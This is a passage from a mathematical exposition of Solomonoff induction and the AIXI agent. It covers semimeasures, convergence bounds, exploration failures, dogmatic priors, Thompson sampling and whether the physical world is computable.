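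The normalised mixture is not lower semicomputable, so it falls outside Levin's class. If it were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, because it is a measure. But it dominates every computable measure, and no computable measure can do that.

One could instead remove the contribution of every run that stops printing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for at least one universal machine, the resulting mixture isn't even limit-computable. Whether a program ever halts can be computed in the limit by answering "no" until it halts, so the answer changes at most once. No method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer about whether a program will keep printing forever, because after any pause it may or may not print again.

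Even without normalisation, the mixture's predictions are harder to compute than its probabilities. The forecast for a 1 after *x* is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*). A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall as they improve. If the current estimates are 0.10 and 0.20, the estimated forecast is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 if the second estimate rises to 0.25, and then climbs to 0.8 if the first rises to 0.20. The forecasts are limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter showed that they are not lower semicomputable.

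Sterkenburg has a simpler proof, a variation on Putnam's construction. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then search for a number of ones after which the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. Such a number exists because the mixture learns to predict an endless row of ones, and the program can detect it because the rising estimate eventually passes 1/2. The program prints that many ones and then a 0, searches for a further run of ones that brings the forecast above 1/2 again, prints that run and another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but each of its infinitely many zeros comes when the forecast for 1 is above 1/2. The mixture would then fail to learn a computable sequence, which dominance rules out.

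Anyone who uses the mixture to forecast must stop approximating it before the next symbol arrives. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that this predictor never learns.

### Death, the end of the data, or ignorance

AIXI's hypotheses leave some probability unassigned at every step, and researchers disagree about what this means.

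Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, interprets the missing probability as the chance that the data end. Campbell imagines a black box that falls to Earth and stamps zeros and ones on a tape. Nobody knows how it works, so it may stop at any time. If the string 010 has probability 0.6, and its extensions 0100 and 0101 have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the missing 0.2 is the chance that the box prints 010 and then stops. Campbell therefore objects to normalisation, which makes sense only if one knows beforehand that the box will never stop.

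Sterkenburg objects that the symbols in the sequence could encode the end of the data, which would remove the need for missing probability. This works for a box that signals when it has finished, but not for one stuck in an endless calculation, because no general method can tell when that has happened.

An agent stops acting when its percepts stop, since its policy chooses an action only after a percept arrives. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an agent which maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 at every later step, because percepts that never arrive and rewards of 0 both add nothing to the sum of rewards.

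Under this reading, the agent's behaviour depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Normally, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But Martin and colleagues show that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are at least 0 (and some action has positive value), and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step *t* are multiplied by 2 to the power −*t*. Always playing safe has a value of 1, and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always playing safe then has a value of −2 and always taking the risk has a value of −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky action, which is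 likely to kill it.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of survival rises with experience. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to the program that stops on reading 0 and to a program that prints ones forever. The missing probability for the first symbol is 1/4. After ten ones it is about 0.0005, because each 1 halves the first program's weight relative to the second's. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the history it experiences, whatever the true chance is. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has not tried.

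Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They propose that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. On their view, a program that stops producing output has only stopped giving forecasts and has not predicted that anything will end. A semimeasure then represents the set of probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These measures may assign the missing probability after a string to any continuation of that string.

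An agent needs a rule for choosing actions when it has a set of measures instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which in this setting is the expected value under the worst measure in the set. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation has a reward of 0 forever, so the result is the same as under the death reading. With other rewards the two can disagree. For the safe and risky actions, the worst case after the percepts end is the lower of the two rewards at every later step, which gives these values:

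| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2: safe | Rewards 1 and 2: risky | Rewards −2 and −1: safe | Rewards −2 and −1: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the ignorance reading, the risky action is better by 1/3 on both scales, so subtracting 3 no longer changes the agent's choice. The worst-case value is also lower semicomputable under fairly general conditions, whereas the value under the death reading may not be if some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a better-justified form of normalisation.

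An informal essay about the same research, *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, argues against interpreting missing probability as death. Programs are most likely to stop producing output after simple strings, many of which have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also expect someone to destroy its hardware without expecting its percepts to end. It might instead predict endless blank observations and actions that no longer have any effect. This is a good reason not to equate missing probability with death, but it leaves open what an agent should do about the missing probability.

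### Is the wider assumption natural?

The original assumption was that a program with a random tape produces the data and never stops. The wider class corresponds to the assumption that such a program may stop producing data at any point. Sterkenburg finds this assumption less natural because it introduces a possibility that was not in the prediction problem, and because it is unclear what it means for a predictor to converge to the forecasts of a law whose probabilities can sum to less than one.

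Sterkenburg also questions what the widening achieves. It was meant to provide a universal predictor that is still computable in some sense, but the resulting mixture's forecasts are only limit-computable. If we accept an uncomputable predictor, we could use the plain mixture over the computable measures, which is a proper measure, learns every computable law, and directly expresses the original assumption.

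One possible answer comes from Leike and Hutter's view that an ideal model is useless unless a program can approximate it. They therefore require the model to be at least limit-computable. Levin's mixture meets this requirement, and they show that removing the silent runs can violate it. But this advantage is small, because any computable rule for stopping the approximation gives a predictor that fails on some computable sequence. Limit-computability therefore provides a series of better and better approximations, none of them universal.

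One can also treat the members of the class as rival prediction methods instead of possible worlds, like the experts that the mixture nearly matched in the three-coin example. We then need to assume only that our methods must be computable, which is much easier to believe than that the world must be. But the mixture would have to be a possible method too, and its forecasts are harder to compute than the semimeasures in the class. Sterkenburg argues that allowing methods at a higher level of computability does not help, because the diagonal argument applies again at each level, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

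This conclusion counts against the claim that Levin's mixture is the best of all possible methods, but not against using it to learn about a computable world. According to the essay on semimeasure theory, most results in the field assume that the true environment is a proper measure, and only the agent's beliefs allow the percepts to end. The silent programs are then extra hypotheses, which the agent keeps because no program can separate them from the rest. Nobody has to believe that the world might be one of them, and a computable world has a positive weight in the mixture with or without them.

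## What is guaranteed when the true world is in the class

The universal mixture gives every computable world a positive weight, so for an observer who only watches, its forecasts approach the true probabilities and their total error has a finite bound. But a positive weight on the true world does not ensure that an agent acts well. AIXI can give the true world a large weight, forecast every percept it receives correctly, and still miss half of the available reward forever.

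### From a positive weight to accurate forecasts

We start with sequences of bits, without actions. Let μ be the true law, a computable measure. The mixture dominates μ because it gives μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ). For every string *x*,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

It follows that the logarithm of μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string, so its average over the strings that μ produces is no larger. That average is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mixture from the truth over the first *n* bits:

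$$D_n=\mathbf E\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\xi(x_1\ldots x_n)}\right]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The bound does not depend on *n*, so the total can never exceed a fixed amount. In the three-coin example, where the class did not contain the true law, the best hypothesis fell behind that law by a further 0.0201 per toss forever.

The next step turns divergence into errors. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its bits, so *D*ₙ is the sum of the expected divergences of the single forecasts. If the true probability of a 1 is *p* and the forecast is *q*, Pinsker's inequality puts the divergence of that forecast at 2(*p* − *q*)² or more. For *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5 the two sides are 0.0201 and 0.0200. The mixture's forecasts for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, but this only raises the divergence. Hence

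$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})-\mu(1\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms tend to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Solomonoff published this result in 1978. Hutter states it with an added constant, because his definition of the mixture, based on random programs, matches the weighted sum only up to a constant factor.

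### A law of 1,000 bits

If the shortest program for the true law has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, plus the constant. Each forecast off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such forecasts over an infinite sequence is at most about 34,700, plus a constant.

The bound is smaller if the world is deterministic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) considers an observer who always guesses the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. When a guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability never falls below 2 to the power −1,000, so the observer makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

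These guarantees are averages or worst cases over the whole future, and the observer cannot use them to predict when the errors will come. A world that prints ones until step 10¹⁰⁰ and zeros afterwards has a short program. The mixture therefore still gives a 0 some probability at the switch, despite all the ones before it, but it will probably predict another 1 and be wrong if this is the true world. Leike notes that the forecasts can converge more slowly than any computable function, even though the total error is small.

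The actual total could also exceed its average, but a large excess is unlikely. Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, measure each error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. For the 1,000-bit law, the expected total of these distances is at most about 693. They prove that the actual total exceeds this bound by *c* or more with probability at most e to the power −*c*/2. For *c* = 20, this probability is less than one in 20,000.

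Good forecasts lead to good decisions as long as the decisions do not affect what happens next. Hutter considers a predictor that makes a choice at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, depending on its choice and the next symbol. Let *L* be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, and *L*′ that of one that uses the mixture. Then

$$\sqrt{L'}\ \le\ \sqrt{L}+\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}.$$

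With 1,000 bits, the last term is about 37.2. By the time the informed predictor has lost 1,000,000, the other predictor has lost at most about 1,076,000, or 7.6 per cent more. When the informed predictor's loss reaches 100 million, the difference is at most 0.75 per cent.

In the earlier example, an agent convinced that a coin was fair refused a profitable 55-cent ticket at every toss. An agent that uses the mixture refuses it only when its forecast for heads is too low by at least 0.05. If the coin's law takes 50 bits to describe, the expected number of refusals is at most about 6,900, and the agent eventually buys every ticket.

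### Merging without dominance

A weaker condition than dominance is enough for convergence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that μ only has to be absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's beliefs. This means that every event with positive probability under μ, including events about the whole infinite sequence, also has positive probability under those beliefs. With probability 1, the observer's probabilities for all future events, however distant, then converge uniformly to the true ones. Statisticians call this merging of opinions.

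An example shows the difference between the two conditions. A machine prints a run of *n* ones followed by a 0, where *n* has probability 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), and then prints fair coin flips forever. The observer believes every bit is a fair coin flip. For *n* = 20, the machine's probability for the opening run is 1/462, while the observer's is 2⁻²¹, which is over 4,500 times smaller. This ratio grows without limit as *n* increases, so the observer's beliefs do not dominate the machine's law.

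They satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and the observer's forecasts are exactly right from the first 0 onwards, which almost surely comes. But the run of ones has infinite expected length, so the expected total squared error is also infinite. Absolute continuity therefore guarantees that the forecasts converge, but it doesn't bound their expected total squared error.

Because the theorem covers distant events, it also lets an observer confirm general laws. In a world that prints only ones, the coin rule (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives the next 1 a probability close to 1 after *n* ones. But it gives the next *k* symbols a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1) of all being ones, which falls to 0 as *k* grows. The rule therefore always gives probability 0 to the claim that every future symbol is a 1. The universal mixture dominates the law of this world, so its probability for that claim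 approaches 1 as *n* grows. Leike makes the same point with the hypothesis that all ravens are black.

### Sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. One unsurprising exception is a fair coin that lands heads forever. The mixture would then forecast heads with near certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. Convergence with probability 1 also does not by itself guarantee that the mixture converges on every sequence that looks properly random.

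Martin-Löf randomness makes this idea precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin if there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n*, the universal mixture assigns its first *n* bits at most *c* times the probability that the coin does. No hypothesis in the class then describes a lasting pattern in the sequence. Almost every sequence of fair coin flips is random in this sense.

Hutter and Muchnik proved that some universal semimeasures fail to converge on one of these sequences. They build the sequence bit by bit, setting the *n*th bit to 0 if the mixture gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and to 1 otherwise. One of the two extensions always stays within this limit, so the sequence is random. They then construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that gives the sequence a high probability but whose forecasts along it do not approach 1/2. Mixing enough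 of this semimeasure into a universal one produces another universal semimeasure whose forecasts along the sequence also fail to approach 1/2.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal semimeasure fails in this way. Leike reports that Lattimore and Hutter later showed that convergence fails in general. Hutter and Muchnik also found a mixture that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but it is not universal. This matters little in practice, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing a sequence on which the universal mixture fails.

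The choice of universal machine matters more. On a different machine, the shortest program for the same law could be a million bits longer, and the bound on the total squared error would rise from about 347 to about 347,000. The bound would still be finite, so the forecasts would converge on either machine. But no guarantee about the first thousand or million forecasts holds for all universal machines.

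### What an agent learns from its own actions

When the agent acts under a fixed policy, the policy and the environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. The mixture dominates this distribution with the same weight as before, so the agent learns to predict the percepts that follow from its own actions.

To compare policies over an endless future, the theory multiplies the reward at step *t* by a discount weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting with factor 0.99, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The value of a policy at step *t* is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by the sum of the remaining weights, so it lies between 0 and 1. Leike proves that, with probability 1, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The proof does not cover actions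 that the agent never takes.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Pressing the left one gives a reward of 1/2. The first press of the right one permanently fixes the reward at 1 per step in the good world and at 0 in the bad world. The agent gives the good world a weight of 0.4 and the bad world 0.6. Pressing right has an expected reward of 0.4 per step and pressing left gives 0.5, so the agent presses left. Both worlds give the same percepts after a left press, so the weights never change and the agent never presses right. If the good world is the true one, the agent predicts its percepts perfectly from the first step but receives only half the reward it could have had.

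The agent chose correctly given its beliefs, since the right button could have ruined it. But a Bayesian agent can also stop exploring when each attempt would make it lose reward for only a limited time.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average over time, come to act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Leike gives a version of the proof that applies to any agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture containing all computable environments, whatever weights it gives them.

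In the environment μ, one action gives a reward of 1/2. The other sends the agent down a corridor, where it receives no reward, and then returns it to the start. If the agent enters at step *t*, the corridor is just long enough that at most a fraction 1/*t* of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a corridor entered at step 1,000 is about 690 steps long.

Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its true value on entering at step *t* is at most 1/*t*. Since it learns the value of its own policy, its estimates at these steps would also approach 0. But μ is deterministic and always fits the history, so its weight never falls below its starting weight *w*. In μ, the agent could get 1/2 at every step by staying out, so it always has a plan that it values at *w*/2 or more. The estimates therefore cannot approach 0, and the agent enters the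 corridor only finitely many times.

A second environment, also computable, matches μ until after that last visit and from then on gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the corridor action. The agent receives the same percepts as in μ, so it behaves the same way and receives 1/2 per step forever when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent's belief in μ stops it from exploring, and that belief was correct until the environment changed.

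### Worlds that pay only after a long run of bad actions

Adding exploration to AIXI helps, but only up to a limit. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best possible value and the policy's own value tends to 0 along the history. They call it weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to 0, so a weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. They prove that for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

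The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the environment μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. If an agent is about to start a run of downs long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight (29 steps with a discount factor of 0.99), its value is at most 3/8, while the best value is 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs in μ, so there is a step *T* after which it makes no more of them.

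A new environment is identical to μ except that, after step *T*, the 29th consecutive down and every down after it earn a reward of 1. The policy never makes a run of 29, so its observations and rewards are the same as in μ, and its value is never above 1/2. A policy that always plays down gives up the reward for 28 steps and then receives 1 forever, which is worth about 0.755. The difference is always at least 1/4, so the first policy is not strongly optimal in the new environment.

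Leike stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. An agent with its own random bits could play down at step *t* with probability *t* to the power −1/29, independently at each step. In μ, its expected future loss tends to 0, yet it almost surely plays down 29 times in a row infinitely often, so it would eventually find the hidden reward. It would take a very long time to perform well, because its probability of playing down would stay above 1/10 until step 10²⁹.

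Weak optimality depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step *k*, it also has a 1/*k* probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log *k* steps. The share of time spent on these bursts shrinks to zero, but the bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, which gives the agent a chance to discover that its current hypothesis is wrong. The policy is uncomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in this setting.

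For some discount functions even weak optimality is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter's example is

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

The weights from step *t* onwards add up to 1/*t*, and half of this total lies in the next *t* steps. The agent's horizon therefore grows in proportion to its age. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps, and at step 1,000,000, half lies in the next million.

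Let up give a reward of 1/2 and down a reward of 1/4. If the policy played down at every step from *t* to 2*t*, its average value over the first 2*t* steps would be at least 1/64 below the best possible. A weakly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. As before, we change the environment after the last such run, so that playing down from some step *t* to step 2*t* unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at most 1/2. Always playing down is worth about 5/8, because half of the weight falls on rewards of 1/4 and half on rewards of 1. The gap remains at least about 1/8, so its average does not tend to 0 either.

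An agent with this discount function must repeatedly explore for as long as it has already lived to rule out such a reward, so exploration takes up a fixed share of its life. The proof also covers uncomputable policies, but again only deterministic ones.

### Priors that lock AIXI into bad behaviour

Changing the universal machine changes prediction bounds by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy π, they construct a universal mixture under which AIXI follows π as long as the expected future reward from π stays above a small chosen threshold.

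Their construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives the same percepts as ξ with the same probabilities. From the first departure onwards, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows π, no percept can shift the weights between ν and ξ, because both give every percept the same probability. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that deviating from π leads to permanent ruin. It expects a value below 0.01 from any other action, so it keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from π, even if π is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

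The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, each weight falls by at most a factor of 200, or less than 8 bits. This change can determine an agent's behaviour forever, although for an observer who only predicts, it raises the bound on the total squared error by at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.6.

A different construction works when the agent cares only about its first *m* steps. Leike and Hutter define a universal machine whose programs all begin with *m* extra bits. The machine uses these bits to scramble the agent's actions before passing them on. Averaged over all possible extra bits, every action leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities. The agent is then indifferent between all policies, so its actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

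These machines are artificial, and the second has no program shorter than *m* bits, so one can object that nobody would choose them. But excluding them requires a principled way to pick a natural universal machine, and Leike and Hutter write that none is in sight. Even in less extreme cases, an agent that acts on its prior may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

The result also undermines other claims that AIXI is optimal. A common measure of intelligence, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible under another prior.

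Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy acts differently from a policy π after some history, then some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever for π's action and 0 forever for any other, so the other policy does worse than π there.

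### Sampling a world instead of averaging over them

An agent can avoid these traps of belief by sometimes acting on its less probable hypotheses. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, the agent picks an environment at random, each with probability equal to its current weight. It follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its weights, and picks again. In Leike's version, it follows each policy until the discount weight still ahead is a small fraction of what remained when it made the pick, and this fraction shrinks towards 0 over time.

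Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that for every environment in a countable class, the expected difference between the best value and the agent's value tends to 0. The expectation is over both the agent's random choices and chance in the environment. The theorem does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's, because the agent is not deterministic and the difference need not converge to 0 along a single history.

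In a deterministic class, this works roughly as follows. If the agent samples an environment that overstates the achievable reward, it receives less than predicted and rejects that environment. If it samples one that understates the achievable reward, its percepts may match the predictions, and it may learn nothing. But the true environment always keeps enough weight that the agent continues to sample it, or one with an equally good policy. The agent then receives more than is possible in the environments that understate the reward, and they lose their weight.

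BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, keeps AIXI's planning but adds separate periods of exploration. If the information it could expect to gain by exploring is above a threshold that slowly falls to 0, it explores for a full horizon. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one step. Lattimore proved that it is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

With the two buttons, a Thompson sampler presses right as soon as it samples the good world, which happens with probability 0.4 each time. The chance of not sampling that world in ten tries is about 0.6 per cent. The sampler soon earns twice as much as AIXI would if the good world is real, but it loses all further reward if the bad world is real, whereas AIXI would have kept its 1/2 per step. It counts as asymptotically optimal in both cases, because no policy could do better once it is in the trap. Lattimore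 and Hutter acknowledge this weakness in their definitions and regard it as unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

Regret is a stricter standard. It is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy for the true environment from the first step. Leike proves that the Thompson sampler's expected regret per step tends to 0 if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions. No agent can achieve this in every computable environment, because a policy that never presses the right button loses 1/2 per step in the good world, and one that eventually presses it loses 1/2 per step from then on in the bad world.

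## Whether the physical world is computable

The guarantees for prediction, and the weaker ones for action, hold only if the true environment has a computable law. For an agent in the physical world, that is a claim about physics. Lattimore and Hutter reach it by applying the Church–Turing thesis to the universe, though the thesis was not originally about physics.

### From calculation by rule to the laws of nature

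In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and the original Church–Turing thesis concerns what such a person could work out with unlimited time and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes this person as following instructions without insight, intuition or ingenuity. Turing argued that a human calculator takes in a limited number of symbols at a glance, has finitely many states of mind and changes one symbol at a time, so a Turing machine can imitate every step. Copeland and Shagrir's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019) stresses that this argument depends on human limits. Turing's student Robin Gandy had already noted that a parallel machine might print any number of symbols at once. Turing's premises also don't apply to a magnetic field, because it isn't following instructions.

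The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate claim. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir (2020) distinguish three versions of it, from weakest to strongest. Under the modest thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes. Under the bold thesis, which they base on 1985 proposals by Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The super-bold thesis adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, such as whether its motion will ever repeat.

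AIXI's assumption is close to the bold thesis with a random tape added, but it is weaker in one way, because only the probabilities of the agent's percepts have to be computable, not the process that produces them. The assumption also doesn't require the super-bold thesis. A universal Turing machine with an endless tape would violate that thesis, because no program can decide in general whether the machine will halt, even though a simple table of rules determines each move.

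Hutter argues that the computable class is large enough for practical purposes, and remarks that finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. It would overturn only the bold thesis, not the original one, because a person with pencil and paper could still calculate no more than before. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, calls the inference from the original thesis to a computable world faulty. Gandy tried to prove that the universe is computable from general assumptions about causation and how things divide into parts. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, argue that his proof fails.

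Michael Nielsen instead argued from the Church–Turing thesis to a limit on physics. The general rules of quantum mechanics permit, for example, an evolution that flips a marker exactly when the program whose number is stored beside it halts. Nielsen showed that if anyone could carry out evolutions and measurements of this kind, they would contradict the thesis, and he concluded that nature must allow only a restricted set of evolutions and measurements. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects this conclusion. The thesis is well established, but none of the evidence for it comes from observing what physical systems can do, so we can't use the thesis to determine which physical laws are possible.

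Sterkenburg quotes a similar point from the statistician Mark Schervish, who said in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". This shows that whether nature is computable is a question for physics, but it doesn't show that nature is uncomputable.

### Quantum chance and slow simulation

If the universe can produce an endless sequence of genuinely random bits, the bold thesis as Copeland and Shagrir state it is almost surely false, because such a sequence is almost surely uncomputable. The random tape removes this objection but leaves open whether the probabilities are computable.

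In quantum mechanics, each possible outcome has a complex number called an amplitude, and the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's magnitude. If a photon is polarised at 30° to a filter's axis, its amplitude for passing is cos 30°, so it passes with probability 3/4. A program can reproduce this probability by reading two random bits and letting the photon through unless both are 1.

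Larger experiments work the same way. A system of *n* two-state particles has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and each time step multiplies them by a matrix. If the starting amplitudes and the matrix entries are computable, the final amplitudes are too, because they are finite sums of products of those numbers. A program can then square their magnitudes and use its random tape to pick an outcome with the right probability.

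A program can simulate experiments on entangled particles by using both detector settings to calculate the joint probabilities of the results. Bell's theorem rules out any account in which each particle has predetermined results and is unaffected by the distant measurement. It doesn't rule out such a program, because the program doesn't have to be spread out in space as the particles are.

Stochastically computable environments can also include chaotic motion. Copeland and Shagrir describe a particle, invented by Cristopher Moore, that bounces between mirrors so that any error in its position doubles every round. Predicting its position to within 1/2 after *k* rounds requires knowing the starting position to within 2 to the power −(*k* + 1). If the starting position is random with a computable distribution, the program can draw more digits of that position from the tape as they begin to affect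 the motion.

These simulations can be impractically slow. Three hundred two-state particles have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that most researchers expect that ordinary computers cannot simulate nature efficiently. The usual example is Peter Shor's quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers much faster than any known classical method. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) proposes as an axiom of physics that no physical device can efficiently solve all problems whose solutions are easy to check. AIXI's class of environments has no limit on computation time, so neither limit would affect whether our world belongs to it.

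### A wave of uncomputable height

A law that turns computable conditions into uncomputable results would be a real threat to the assumption. As Copeland and Shagrir report, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can do this.

Let *a*(1), *a*(2), … be the numbers of the programs that halt, in the order in which a search discovers them. Suppose the medium starts at rest, with a displacement that depends only on the distance *r* from a central point:

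$$F(r)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-a(n)}\,\frac{\sin\!\big(2^n(r-1)\big)}{2^n}.$$

A program can compute *F* to any precision, because all the terms after the *N*th add up to less than 2 to the power −*N*. If waves travel at speed 1, the wave equation gives a displacement at the centre at time *t* of *F*(*t*) + *tF*′(*t*). At *t* = 1 every sine is zero and the slope of every term, apart from its factor 2 to the power −*a*(*n*), is 1. The displacement is therefore

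$$F(1)+F'(1)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-a(n)}.$$

The *k*th binary digit of this number is 1 exactly if program *k* halts, so no program can compute the number. Here the evolution itself is uncomputable at a definite place and time.

The example needs infinitely fine ripples in the starting state. If *r* is in metres, the 120th ripple has a wavelength of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶ metres, which is below the Planck length, where physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down. If the ripples stopped there, the displacement would be a fraction that a program could print. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky raised two objections to the original result, and Copeland and Shagrir repeat both: such a complicated starting state would hardly arise naturally, and physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal digits. Pitowsky still thought the result showed that physical processes need not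 preserve computability. Whether the required starting states are physically possible remains open.

### Uncomputable sums and endless computations

In 1986 Robert Geroch and James Hartle considered theories whose predictions no algorithm can extract. According to Copeland and Shagrir, they suggested that quantum physics might require such theories, and argued that this should trouble physicists no more than unsolvable problems trouble mathematicians. Their main example was an approach to quantum gravity that calculates a prediction by summing over the possible shapes of four-dimensional spacetime. No program can decide in general whether two descriptions give the same shape, so a program that tried to form the sum could not always determine whether it had already counted a shape.

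If such a theory were true, the probabilities of ordinary observations could be uncomputable, which would put the world outside AIXI's class. But the obstacle applies to one way of calculating the sum, and another method might give the same number. The theory is also unconfirmed.

General relativity provides another candidate for an uncomputable physical process. In some of its solutions, the Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, one traveller's entire endless future lies within another's finite past. Copeland and Shagrir describe a machine that would use this to determine whether a program halts. An observer writes down 0 and sends the program to a computer, which runs it and sends back a signal only if it halts. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour on the observer's clock, the computer's entire future has passed, so the digit is the correct answer.

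In the version by István Németi and colleagues, the computer stays on Earth while the observer enters a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Each step of the computer follows a computable rule. Normally, an observer would have to watch forever to see that the computer never stops, but in this spacetime the observer could learn whether it ever stops at a definite time. The observer's percepts would then follow an uncomputable law, so this would be a genuine counterexample.

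It is doubtful that anyone could build the machine. John Earman and John Norton pointed out that signals from the computer would reach the observer at extremely high frequencies and might destroy the receiver. The computation may also need unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter and energy, which seems to conflict with quantum gravity. Németi and others have proposed solutions to both problems, but these are controversial. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) argues that a process counts against the thesis only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values of a function, and that nobody has shown this for any proposed counterexample.

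### The spectral gap

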